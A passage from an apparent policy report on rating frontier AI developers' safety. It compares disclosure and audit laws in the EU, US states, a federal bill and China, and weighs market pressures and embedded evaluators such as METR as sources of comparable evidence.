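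Governance grades need a fixed expiry date, such as one year, because no automatic test would reveal that managers had begun to ignore their safety staff. An upgrade should require as much evidence as a first rating. Otherwise, a developer that lost its grade over a serious flaw could regain it by promising to fix the flaw.

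## Which laws require the information

Several governments now legally require developers to provide some of the information in the disclosure schedule. Developers have to publish part of this information and send much of the rest only to officials, auditors or business customers. None of the laws in this section gives raters their own right of access, so developers can ignore raters' questions.

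The laws also cover different developers. The EU's strictest duties apply above 10²⁵ training operations, while California, New York and Illinois use a threshold of 10²⁶. B-1 falls between the two thresholds whichever way B counts the operations. If A-1 took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and B has no larger model, the state laws require A, but not B, to publish its safety policy. A rater that relied on those laws would know far more about A than about B.

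### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes separate duties on developers of general-purpose models and providers of high-risk systems. B has the developer's duties for B-1. If the bank's loan adviser evaluates people's creditworthiness, it is a high-risk system, and the bank will have the provider's duties.

Since 2 August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. Developers must give the full documentation to authorities only when asked. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

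The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The general-purpose AI code of practice sets out how to do this, and developers can sign it to show that they comply. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each of these models, with the evaluation results and their reasons for releasing it. They must use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they looked early and found nobody suitable.

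A rater will see little of the report. Signatories have to publish a summary of it only where that is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and two developers could reasonably disagree about when it is. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and a rater's staff might be among them, but the AI Act's confidentiality rules would stop them from basing a rating on what they saw.

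Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems like the loan adviser, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products, such as lifts, that already have their own EU safety rules. The bank will then have to document the adviser's data and tests, keep logs, report serious incidents and register the adviser in a public database. The database will show the system's provider and purpose, but only the bank and the authorities will have the test records. Most providers of standalone systems can also check their own compliance. A rater can therefore see that the bank claims to meet the requirements, but not by how much.

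### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have laws on frontier developers, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Illinois's rules on safety frameworks and audits start a year later.

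Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini treats this definition as common to all three laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) says that New York also requires more than $100 million in compute costs and counts a risk as catastrophic at 100 deaths or serious injuries, while the other two states use more than 50. Both New York figures appeared in the bill that the state's legislature passed in 2025. The governor signed it on condition that lawmakers amend it to follow California's law more closely, so the amended text is the better source for New York's thresholds.

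The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), for example, requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The act doesn't require developers to disclose the number of parameters, the training compute, anything about training data, or the test conditions a rater would need to compare two scores.

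Of the three states, only Illinois requires the risk summaries to be in a machine-readable format. That will save raters some manual data entry, but the act doesn't specify which fields the file must contain. One developer could enter "cyber risk: moderate" and another "28% of tasks solved in ten attempts", and software could read both entries but couldn't compare them.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, has no compute or revenue threshold. Since the start of 2026, it has covered generative AI systems offered to Californians if the developer released or substantially modified them after 2021. It therefore applies to B as well as A, but the disclosures made under it so far have been too vague to grade.

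### Incident reports that raters won't see

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours in Illinois and New York, and within 15 days in California, as Levi and colleagues note. If people are in imminent danger, Illinois requires developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition leaves out some of the events a rater would most want to know about. In Illinois, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a thief copied A-1's weights in March and nobody had been hurt by June, A would probably have nothing to report in Illinois. Under the EU's code of practice, A would have to report the theft to the AI Office within five days.

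Raters can't get the reports from the state either. The Illinois General Assembly exempted them from freedom-of-information requests, along with developers' assessments of the risks from internal use and any audit papers the state holds. From January 2029, the state's emergency management agency will publish an annual report, but it will contain only anonymous, combined figures. If it lists four incidents among nine developers, a rater won't know whether they happened at four companies or one.

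The Illinois act helps raters by forbidding frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The wording doesn't limit the ban to published documents, so it would seem to apply if a developer told a rater in a confidential questionnaire that its filters had passed a test they had failed. Only the attorney general could enforce the ban, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, but it would still give developers a reason not to exaggerate.

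### What an Illinois auditor will check

From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result. According to DLA Piper, no other US law on AI requires a third-party audit.

The auditor can see whatever materials are reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The act refers to "materials" and doesn't mention staff or systems, so a developer could argue that it needn't let the auditor interview engineers or run the model. Even the lowest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose includes both. A careful auditor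 would settle this access in the contract.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the audit method. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

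The state may not see much more than the public does. DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to read the unredacted report, and the act gives officials access only "with redactions". But the freedom-of-information exemption covers unredacted audit reports in the state's possession, so lawmakers seem to have expected the state to obtain some. If no official can compare the two versions, the developer decides for itself whether its redactions are justified.

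Raters may also have to wait until late 2028 or 2029 for the first reports, because the act sets a date for hiring the auditor but not for finishing the work.

### Why a compliance audit isn't a rating

The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer met the legal requirements and followed its own safety framework. The act requires the framework to cover ten subjects, such as danger thresholds and the security of unreleased weights, but the developer decides how demanding to be on each.

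Suppose B trains a larger model and comes under the law. A's framework contains 40 specific commitments, including a promise that before staff can use any new model, A will test whether it can help with cyberattacks. B's contains five, and its only promise on cyberattacks is to "consider appropriate testing". A keeps 38 of its 40 commitments, and the auditor reports two material deviations. B keeps all five and gets a clean report. On this evidence A is probably the more careful company, but a reader who saw only the audit results would prefer B.

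A developer that expects an audit therefore has a reason to promise less. The audit also makes its promises more credible, because someone checks them. Which effect is stronger will depend partly on whether anyone scores the frameworks, as SaferAI does. A vague framework would pass the audit but get a low SaferAI score, and readers with both results could see that the developer had passed by promising little.

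A rater should use the audit report as evidence about individual items, for example that A's safety committee reviewed the release of A-1, and score those items on its own scale rather than convert "substantially complied" into points. The report's usefulness depends on what is redacted. A deviation described as "testing of [redacted] was late by [redacted]" would be of little use for grading.

### Laws about the verifiers

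California has also passed a law about the organisations that check developers, which it calls IVOs. SB 813, signed by the governor on 9 September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to create a system for designating them. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary and says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The agency then has until 1 January 2028 to publish the application requirements and the criteria for designation.

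To qualify, an IVO will need technical expertise, a method for choosing its metrics, and independence from the companies it assesses. It can accept payment from them at market rates, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. Each year it must send the agency and the legislature a report that summarizes its standards and methods and describes any change in its funding that affects its independence. The agency must consider suspending IVOs for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

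The law explicitly does not require developers or deployers to hire an IVO. It also gives IVOs no right of access, so an IVO will see only what a developer agrees to in a contract. Earlier drafts gave developers a stronger reason to take part. Under one draft, a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-approved body had certified the model that caused the harm. Under the final law, an audit done to a recognised standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

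The most promising clause for raters requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards, where practicable, to promote "consistency, comparability, and reliability". The agency could use this clause to ask every IVO to report the same items in the same form. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and these groups would be a sensible place to propose a disclosure schedule.

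Some drafts of SB 813 would have taken effect only if the legislature also passed AB 1405, but the final law dropped that condition, so California can designate IVOs without AB 1405. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report misconduct by them. Buyers could use enrolment to see which auditors are in business, whereas the state reviews an applicant's competence before designating it as an IVO.

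Other states are moving more cautiously. Connecticut has chosen a pilot for verifiers. According to Wilson Sonsini, its SB 5 also protects frontier developers' staff who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to have anonymous reporting channels by 1 January 2027. Virginia has told officials to study whether a system of IVOs would work. New York's bill A11636 covers verifiers' access to developers, which California's law leaves out. The bill will lapse if it doesn't become law before the legislative session ends this year.

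### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go much further than any state law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it with four other members on 23 July 2026, and that it went to two committees the same day. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

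The bill uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the states, but then sorts developers by spending as well as revenue. It has two size classes above the basic one:

| Class | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

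The bill's spending threshold would cover some companies that the state laws miss. A developer that earns $20 million a year and spends $400 million a year on AI would be large under the bill but is below Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold. Conversely, a company that earns $600 million a year and spends $200 million on AI is large in Illinois, but under the bill it would be an ordinary frontier developer and would not need an audit. Spending is probably the better guide, since a start-up can train a dangerous model before it has many customers.

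The compliance audit closely follows the one in Illinois, but the auditor would also have access to staff and systems. The IVO would instead judge whether the framework and the developer's governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, and it could recommend changes. It would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and its report would have to describe any material limit on what it saw.

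The IVO would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If new information showed that an earlier finding no longer held, the IVO would have seven days to report it. This resembles the rule that a grade should lapse when one of its assumptions fails. The department could order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, which would be one of the few ways to learn whether two verifiers agree.

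Developers would still choose and pay their IVO, as bond issuers choose and pay their rater. To limit the resulting conflict of interest, the bill would let the department revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless the IVO had warned of the problem and the developer hadn't fixed it. However, the bill would also protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct. Few organisations might take the work without that protection, but it would make losing the licence the main penalty for carelessness.

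The public would get a redacted copy of each IVO report within 30 days. If officials thought a redaction was too broad, the department would compare the redacted copy with the original. Illinois has no such procedure. Raters would benefit from these reviews even though they couldn't start one themselves.

### Acceptable risk under the bill

An IVO's verdict would still not be a rating, because under the bill a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

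Suppose A-1 brings expected benefits of $50 billion a year and expected catastrophic losses of $10 billion. B's larger model brings benefits of $3 billion and expected losses of $5 billion. A-1 passes and B's model fails, although A-1's expected losses are twice as large. An insurer that read the verdicts as a safety ranking would wrongly rank A-1 as the safer model.

There is a good argument for weighing benefits, since a rule based only on risk might ban a model that could help cure a major disease because of a tiny chance of disaster. Drug regulators also accept some harm in return for a cure. But the calculation depends on probabilities that nobody can measure well. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a model's benefits are worth $20 billion a year, the model passes only if the annual risk is below 2%. One honest IVO might estimate 0.1% and another 5%, and a year without a catastrophe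 would hardly help to show which was right.

Under the bill, each applicant for a licence proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The department would set minimum requirements for assessments, but two IVOs could meet them and still measure different things. A rater should therefore use the evidence in an IVO's report, such as test results and weaknesses found, and ignore the benefits when grading safety.

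The bill lets the department set the formats for transparency reports, audits and IVO reports, so the department could make the evidence comparable without a new law. Requiring the same items, definitions and units from everyone would amount to a federal disclosure schedule for catastrophic risk. But the department could choose not to use this power.

### China's filing rules

China regulates services rather than models. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The requirement has no compute threshold, so small developers have to file too. The administration publishes lists of registered services and the companies behind them, but not the assessments.

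The Chinese standard for these assessments sets common pass marks, which the US laws lack. For example, a service should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought not to answer. Two things limit how useful the results are to a safety rater. Each company writes its own bank of test questions, so 96% at one company and 98% at another don't show which service is stricter. And many of the forbidden subjects are political, such as calls to overthrow the government, and have little to do with whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

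To include a Chinese developer, a rater would have to ask the company directly for the assessment. The rater could then score the parts that match its own schedule, such as how the company filtered its training data, and test the rest itself.

### Trade secrets

Developers object that mandatory disclosure could reveal trade secrets, and xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013 is partly based on this objection. The objection has merit when a law requires publication but is much weaker when the law requires a confidential audit. Illinois lets developers redact what they publish and control how auditors handle their files, and the federal bill would allow security rules for IVOs if they are "narrowly tailored" to protect secrets.

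These protections address the developers' objection but make it harder for raters to compare developers. If developer A cuts its safeguard error rates from the public audit report as a trade secret and another developer leaves them in, the rater can't compare the two, even though both auditors saw the figures. Lawmakers could solve most of this by letting the auditor pass a fixed list of results to qualified raters in confidence. They could also make developers replace a redacted figure with a range. Knowing that a filter misses between 1% and 5% of dangerous requests is still useful to a reader, and it gives a competitor almost no advantage.

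### Overlapping rules

Companies also complain about having to satisfy many similar laws. Levi and colleagues, who advise such companies, describe the Illinois act as part of an "emerging patchwork" and note that it passed although the Trump administration strongly opposed state rules for AI developers. One serious incident at developer A could require reports to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, with four deadlines and several definitions.

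DLA Piper, by contrast, sees the same laws as an emerging national standard, because three large states now require nearly the same things. Developers can often reuse one document. Illinois accepts a transparency report that forms part of a system card, and SB 813 requires California's agency to accept existing audits that meet its requirements. Illinois would also let a developer follow a federal standard instead if it matches the state's rules on risk, incidents and independent audits. No federal law now requires such audits, so developers can't use this option yet.

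The audits are a modest expense for the companies that must pay for them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the second assurance level costs $1 million or more, and $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer that counts as large in Illinois. The federal bill could be harder on start-ups. A developer that just reached the bill's lower class would earn about $17 million a year, so a $1 million audit would take 6% of its revenue. But it would also be spending more than $330 million a year on AI, so it could probably afford the audit.

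The FRONTIER Act would address overlap by barring states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the bill's targets. The bill seems unlikely to affect AB 2013, which isn't about catastrophic risk, or SB 813, which imposes nothing on developers.

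The sponsors had released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's view that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes the auditing of frontier AI, welcomed the July bill's narrower limits on states and its strong auditing rules. The July limits cover a narrower subject, but the bill gives no end date for them, while those in the June draft would have ended after three years.

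Replacing the state laws with the federal one would give raters reports on whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate, and the theft of weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. But the federal ban on false statements covers only what a developer knowingly misstates in a transparency report, so if the Illinois ban disappeared, a developer that misled a rater in a private questionnaire would no longer risk a penalty under either law.

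### Rules that arrive before the methods

A third objection is that governments are demanding things nobody yet knows how to do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework relies on methods that "do not yet exist" for its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits.

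Any law that requires a reliable measure of catastrophic risk is open to the fair criticism that the science isn't ready. That criticism applies much less to most of the disclosure schedule. Developers don't need a scientific breakthrough to list the versions of a model in service, count training compute by stage or keep a register of test runs. Those items need agreed definitions, which regulators could set now while research on the harder questions continues.

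### What each law would give a rater

The table compares the regimes on the four kinds of information in the disclosure schedule. "Public" marks information that any rater can use. The other recipients would need permission, and sometimes a change in the law, to share what they receive.

| Regime and start date | Technical | Training data | Evaluation | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models: August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Architecture, size and compute: authorities on request. Shorter version: companies that build on the model | Summary: public. More detail: authorities | Above 10²⁵ operations, results: AI Office; summary sometimes public | Above 10²⁵ operations, serious incidents and security: AI Office |
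| EU, high-risk systems: December 2027 or August 2028 | Purpose and provider: public. Design: authorities | Data records: authorities | Accuracy: deployers. Test records: authorities | Logs and serious incidents: authorities |
| California SB 53: January 2026 | Release date, languages and uses: public | None | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments: public | Safety framework: public. Incidents and internal use: state |
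| California AB 2013: January 2026 | None | Summary: public | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act: January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | None | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315: January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Similar to SB 53 | None | Machine-readable summaries: public | Framework and redacted audit report: public. Unredacted material: auditor. Incidents and internal use: state |
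| California SB 813: January 2027; criteria due by January 2028 | None | None | IVOs' own methods: state | None |
| FRONTIER Act: not law | Similar to SB 53 | None by name; IVO can ask if relevant | Assessment results: public. Full records: IVO | Redacted audit and IVO reports: public. Incidents and internal use: Commerce Department |
| China's filing rules: August 2023 for generative AI | Type of algorithm: authorities. Name of service: public | Checks on sources and content: authorities | Security assessment: authorities | Complaint channels: public |

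## Voluntary agreements and market pressure for disclosure

No law entitles a rater to a developer's records, so raters depend on developers sharing them voluntarily or under pressure from someone they can't risk refusing. According to one economic argument, developers should need little pressure, because safe developers gain by proving they are safe, and buyers will then assume the worst about any developer that stays silent.

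### When silence reads as bad news

Suppose five developers have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each knows its own score, and buyers know the five scores but not which developer has which. If nobody discloses, buyers assume every developer scored the average, 60, so the developers with 80 and 100 gain by disclosing. The remaining three now average 40, so the one with 60 discloses too. That leaves an average of 30, so the developer with 40 discloses. Buyers can then work out that the last developer scored 20.

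Economists call this unravelling. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for it, that buyers can verify quality and that disclosure costs nothing. AI developers rarely meet either. Suppose disclosure costs the equivalent of 25 points, because it invites a copyright lawsuit or helps a competitor. The developers with 80 and 100 still disclose. The one with 60 would be left with 35 if it disclosed, less than the 40 that buyers assume of a silent developer, so three of the five stay silent.

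Buyers must also believe that a silent developer has something to disclose. If half of all developers never ran the test, whatever their true score, and those that scored 20 or 40 hide their results, buyers should expect a silent developer to score

(0.5 × 60 + 0.2 × 30) / 0.7 ≈ 51.

Half of the developers are untested and average 60, while another 20% are hiding their scores and average 30. Together the two groups average about 51, so a developer that scored 40 does better by passing as untested. A rater can prevent this by listing the tests it requires.

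Even a buyer who draws the right conclusion may not care. If someone steals B-1's weights and uses them in a cyberattack, the bank that runs its loan adviser on B-1 may lose nothing. The bank therefore has little reason to pay less for a model whose developer won't discuss security.

Evidence from other markets is mixed. Erlei and colleagues cite research on nutrition labels which found that makers of healthy food disclosed voluntarily, while makers of unhealthy food often didn't until labels became compulsory. Prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices. Public report cards in healthcare changed what providers did, but also led some to select patients by risk. Among AI companies, the low scores in the transparency index suggest that little unravelling has occurred.

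### An experiment with AI "lemons"

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"). Buyers offer an average price, owners of good cars refuse it, and the lemons remain. Erlei and colleagues built a small AI market to see how buyers behave in such a market.

Over ten rounds, participants worked through three kinds of task, such as judging whether a hotel review was deceptive. In each round they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of which were lemons. Every system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score, which represented how well it would generalise. Six groups faced a low, medium or high share of lemons and saw either no scores or only the accuracy score. A seventh group faced a high share and saw both scores.

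Participants who saw no scores used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only slightly from experience. Those who saw accuracy scores delegated about as often but chose better systems. This improvement was enough to offset a doubling of the number of lemons, though it shrank when most systems were lemons. Participants who saw both scores avoided the lemons but delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. On average, they lost about 20% compared with delegating everything.

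Erlei and colleagues conclude that light, enforceable disclosure rules may help users more than complete reports. This supports publishing a few clear grades, but it is a poor argument for giving raters less information, because they need the details to produce those grades. The experiment also used accuracy scores that were already comparable, which AI markets lack. And because the researchers decided what to reveal, the experiment tested how buyers use information but not whether sellers would volunteer it.

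### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Kalkar and colleagues attribute the decision to public and political pressure. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, but it decides whether a passage falls into one of them. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting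 firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The assessors are METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings). Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

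These terms could make two equally careful developers look different. Suppose evaluators find the same flaw at companies A and B in February. A's evaluator publishes in March, while B's agrees to wait until May. A rater that compares the companies in April will mark down only A. Differences in scope cause a similar problem. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face has warned that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes. METR is best placed to help because it works inside both companies and could ask them the same questions.

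### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's November assessment shows how much a reader can learn from such access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have reached only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

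Readers can examine one part of the evidence, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

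Anthropic's redactions removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. They cover most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second analyst might therefore reach a different figure from the same files, but outside analysts cannot check this without access to them.

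The published ratio also isn't enough to rank Anthropic against a competitor. Suppose company A's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gain 20, while company B's used to gain 18 and now gain 27. A's ratio is 2 and B's is only 1.5, but B is still improving faster. A rater would need both companies' yearly gains on the same index.

Readers can make a narrower comparison between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. "Less than 2" would be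 equally accurate for 1.97 and 1.1. A disclosure schedule that required an estimate and a range would have prevented this ambiguity.

METR's spring report on four companies relied much less on hidden evidence. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. A rater that uses both reports should therefore record how much each finding depends on evidence that readers can't see.

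A House of Commons committee has asked Anthropic for that evidence. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to provide the unredacted report, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and saying the refusal reinforced concerns that companies put competition before public safety (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

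Anthropic has a real safety argument against publication, which could speed up progress at other companies and so increase the risk. The argument is much weaker against sharing a confidential copy, which would help competitors only if it leaked. But a parliamentary committee is not set up to recalculate estimates of algorithmic progress. A second evaluator with access to the same files would be a better check on METR's conclusion.

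### How independent an invited evaluator can be

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks independence, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw over conflicts of interest if it were subject to the rules for financial auditors.

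The charge of dependence is only partly convincing. METR has published critical reviews of Anthropic's February and August risk reports, so social ties have not stopped it from reporting unwelcome findings. Those ties may still affect which questions it asks or how it words the answers.

Gyges has a stronger argument about authority. According to Bot Mutiny, METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. A bank can't cancel part of a government examination, so Anthropic's comparison of embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners fails in an important respect. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their access, funding and independence. Giving evaluators legal powers would answer much of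 Gyges's objection.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

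The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break an information rule while raising a legitimate concern. Outsiders lack the evidence to decide between them. Either way, an employee who has read about the case may hesitate to answer an evaluator's question. An access agreement should therefore list what staff may tell the evaluator without asking permission, and protect staff who share that information.

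### One questionnaire for many companies

If developers answered a common set of questions, raters would depend less on separate agreements. The G7 adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023 through its Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD launched a voluntary reporting framework in which organisations describe how they follow the code. Thirteen companies committed at the launch to completing the first reports, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese firms. Meta and xAI were not on that list.

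The framework covers subjects such as risk assessment, security, incident management and content labelling. Participants answer mostly in their own words. When asked how they classify risks, one company might describe a committee that meets every month, while another lists three danger thresholds. A rater can't tell from these answers which company classifies risks better. The reports are most useful for finding out which companies have a given practice.

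A shared questionnaire would be more useful if it asked for claims that someone could prove wrong. Cotra notes that companies don't currently make structured, standardised claims about risk. A claim like "we ran these six tests on this version before staff used it" is easy to check against records, while "we test models for dangerous abilities" is nearly impossible to refute. The OECD could add a few questions that ask for specific claims without replacing the free-text answers.

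### What insurers can ask

Insurers have more leverage than a questionnaire because they can refuse cover or charge more for it. Suppose an insurer expects annual losses of $2 million from a developer with good security and $10 million from one with poor security. If half its customers are of each type and it can't tell them apart, it has to charge each at least $6 million a year to cover its expected losses. A developer with good security could save up to $4 million a year by proving it, which would easily pay for an audit of a single system at any of the three lower assurance levels.

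Cyber insurance suggests that this can work. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) notes that cyber insurers charge less for good security and turn away some applicants without it. It also describes how owners of commercial buildings, facing higher premiums, replaced roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. Customers who give false answers can also lose their coverage. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy because the customer, International Control Services, had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the customer agreed to the cancellation.

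AI developers are harder to insure because, as Tomei and colleagues point out, opaque models make weaknesses difficult to assess, and a fault in one widely used model could cause claims across several industries at once. Given this uncertainty, an insurer may exclude AI from a policy rather than write better questions. Insurers that do ask questions can each use their own form and keep the answers confidential, so a rater would benefit only if insurers agreed on common questions and developers let them share the answers.

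### What large buyers can ask

Tomei and colleagues express a buyer's interest in disclosure with a formula for the risk-adjusted value of an investment:

RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X).

E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of the return, and λ measures how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Suppose the bank expects the loan adviser to earn $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of $6 million, and the bank's λ is 0.5. The adviser is worth 10 − 0.5 × 6 = $7 million to the bank. If B's disclosures reduce the standard deviation to $2 million, the adviser's value rises to $9 million, so the bank could pay up to $2 million more for the same product.

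E(X) includes only the buyer's own returns unless someone adds the costs to others. If the adviser wrongly rejects an applicant, the adviser's value to the bank doesn't fall unless the bank has to pay for the mistake. Buyers are therefore likely to obtain good information about reliability through procurement, but much less about catastrophic risk.

Sellers can also reduce the buyer's risk without disclosing anything. Tomei and colleagues mention AI providers that offered unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses, to keep sales up. An indemnity may satisfy the buyer completely, but it gives a rater no information to assess.

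Governments are large enough buyers to insist on disclosure. In December 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to obtain certain documents when they buy large language models, including an acceptable-use policy and a model, system or data card. The policy's main aim was political neutrality. The history of model cards shows that two suppliers' cards can contain very different information. An agency that attached a disclosure schedule to the contract would get the same items from each supplier.

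### What investors can ask

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public has to file a registration statement, usually Form S-1, describing its business, finances and main risks. Investors can sue over material misstatements or misleading omissions, which gives these filings more weight than a blog post.

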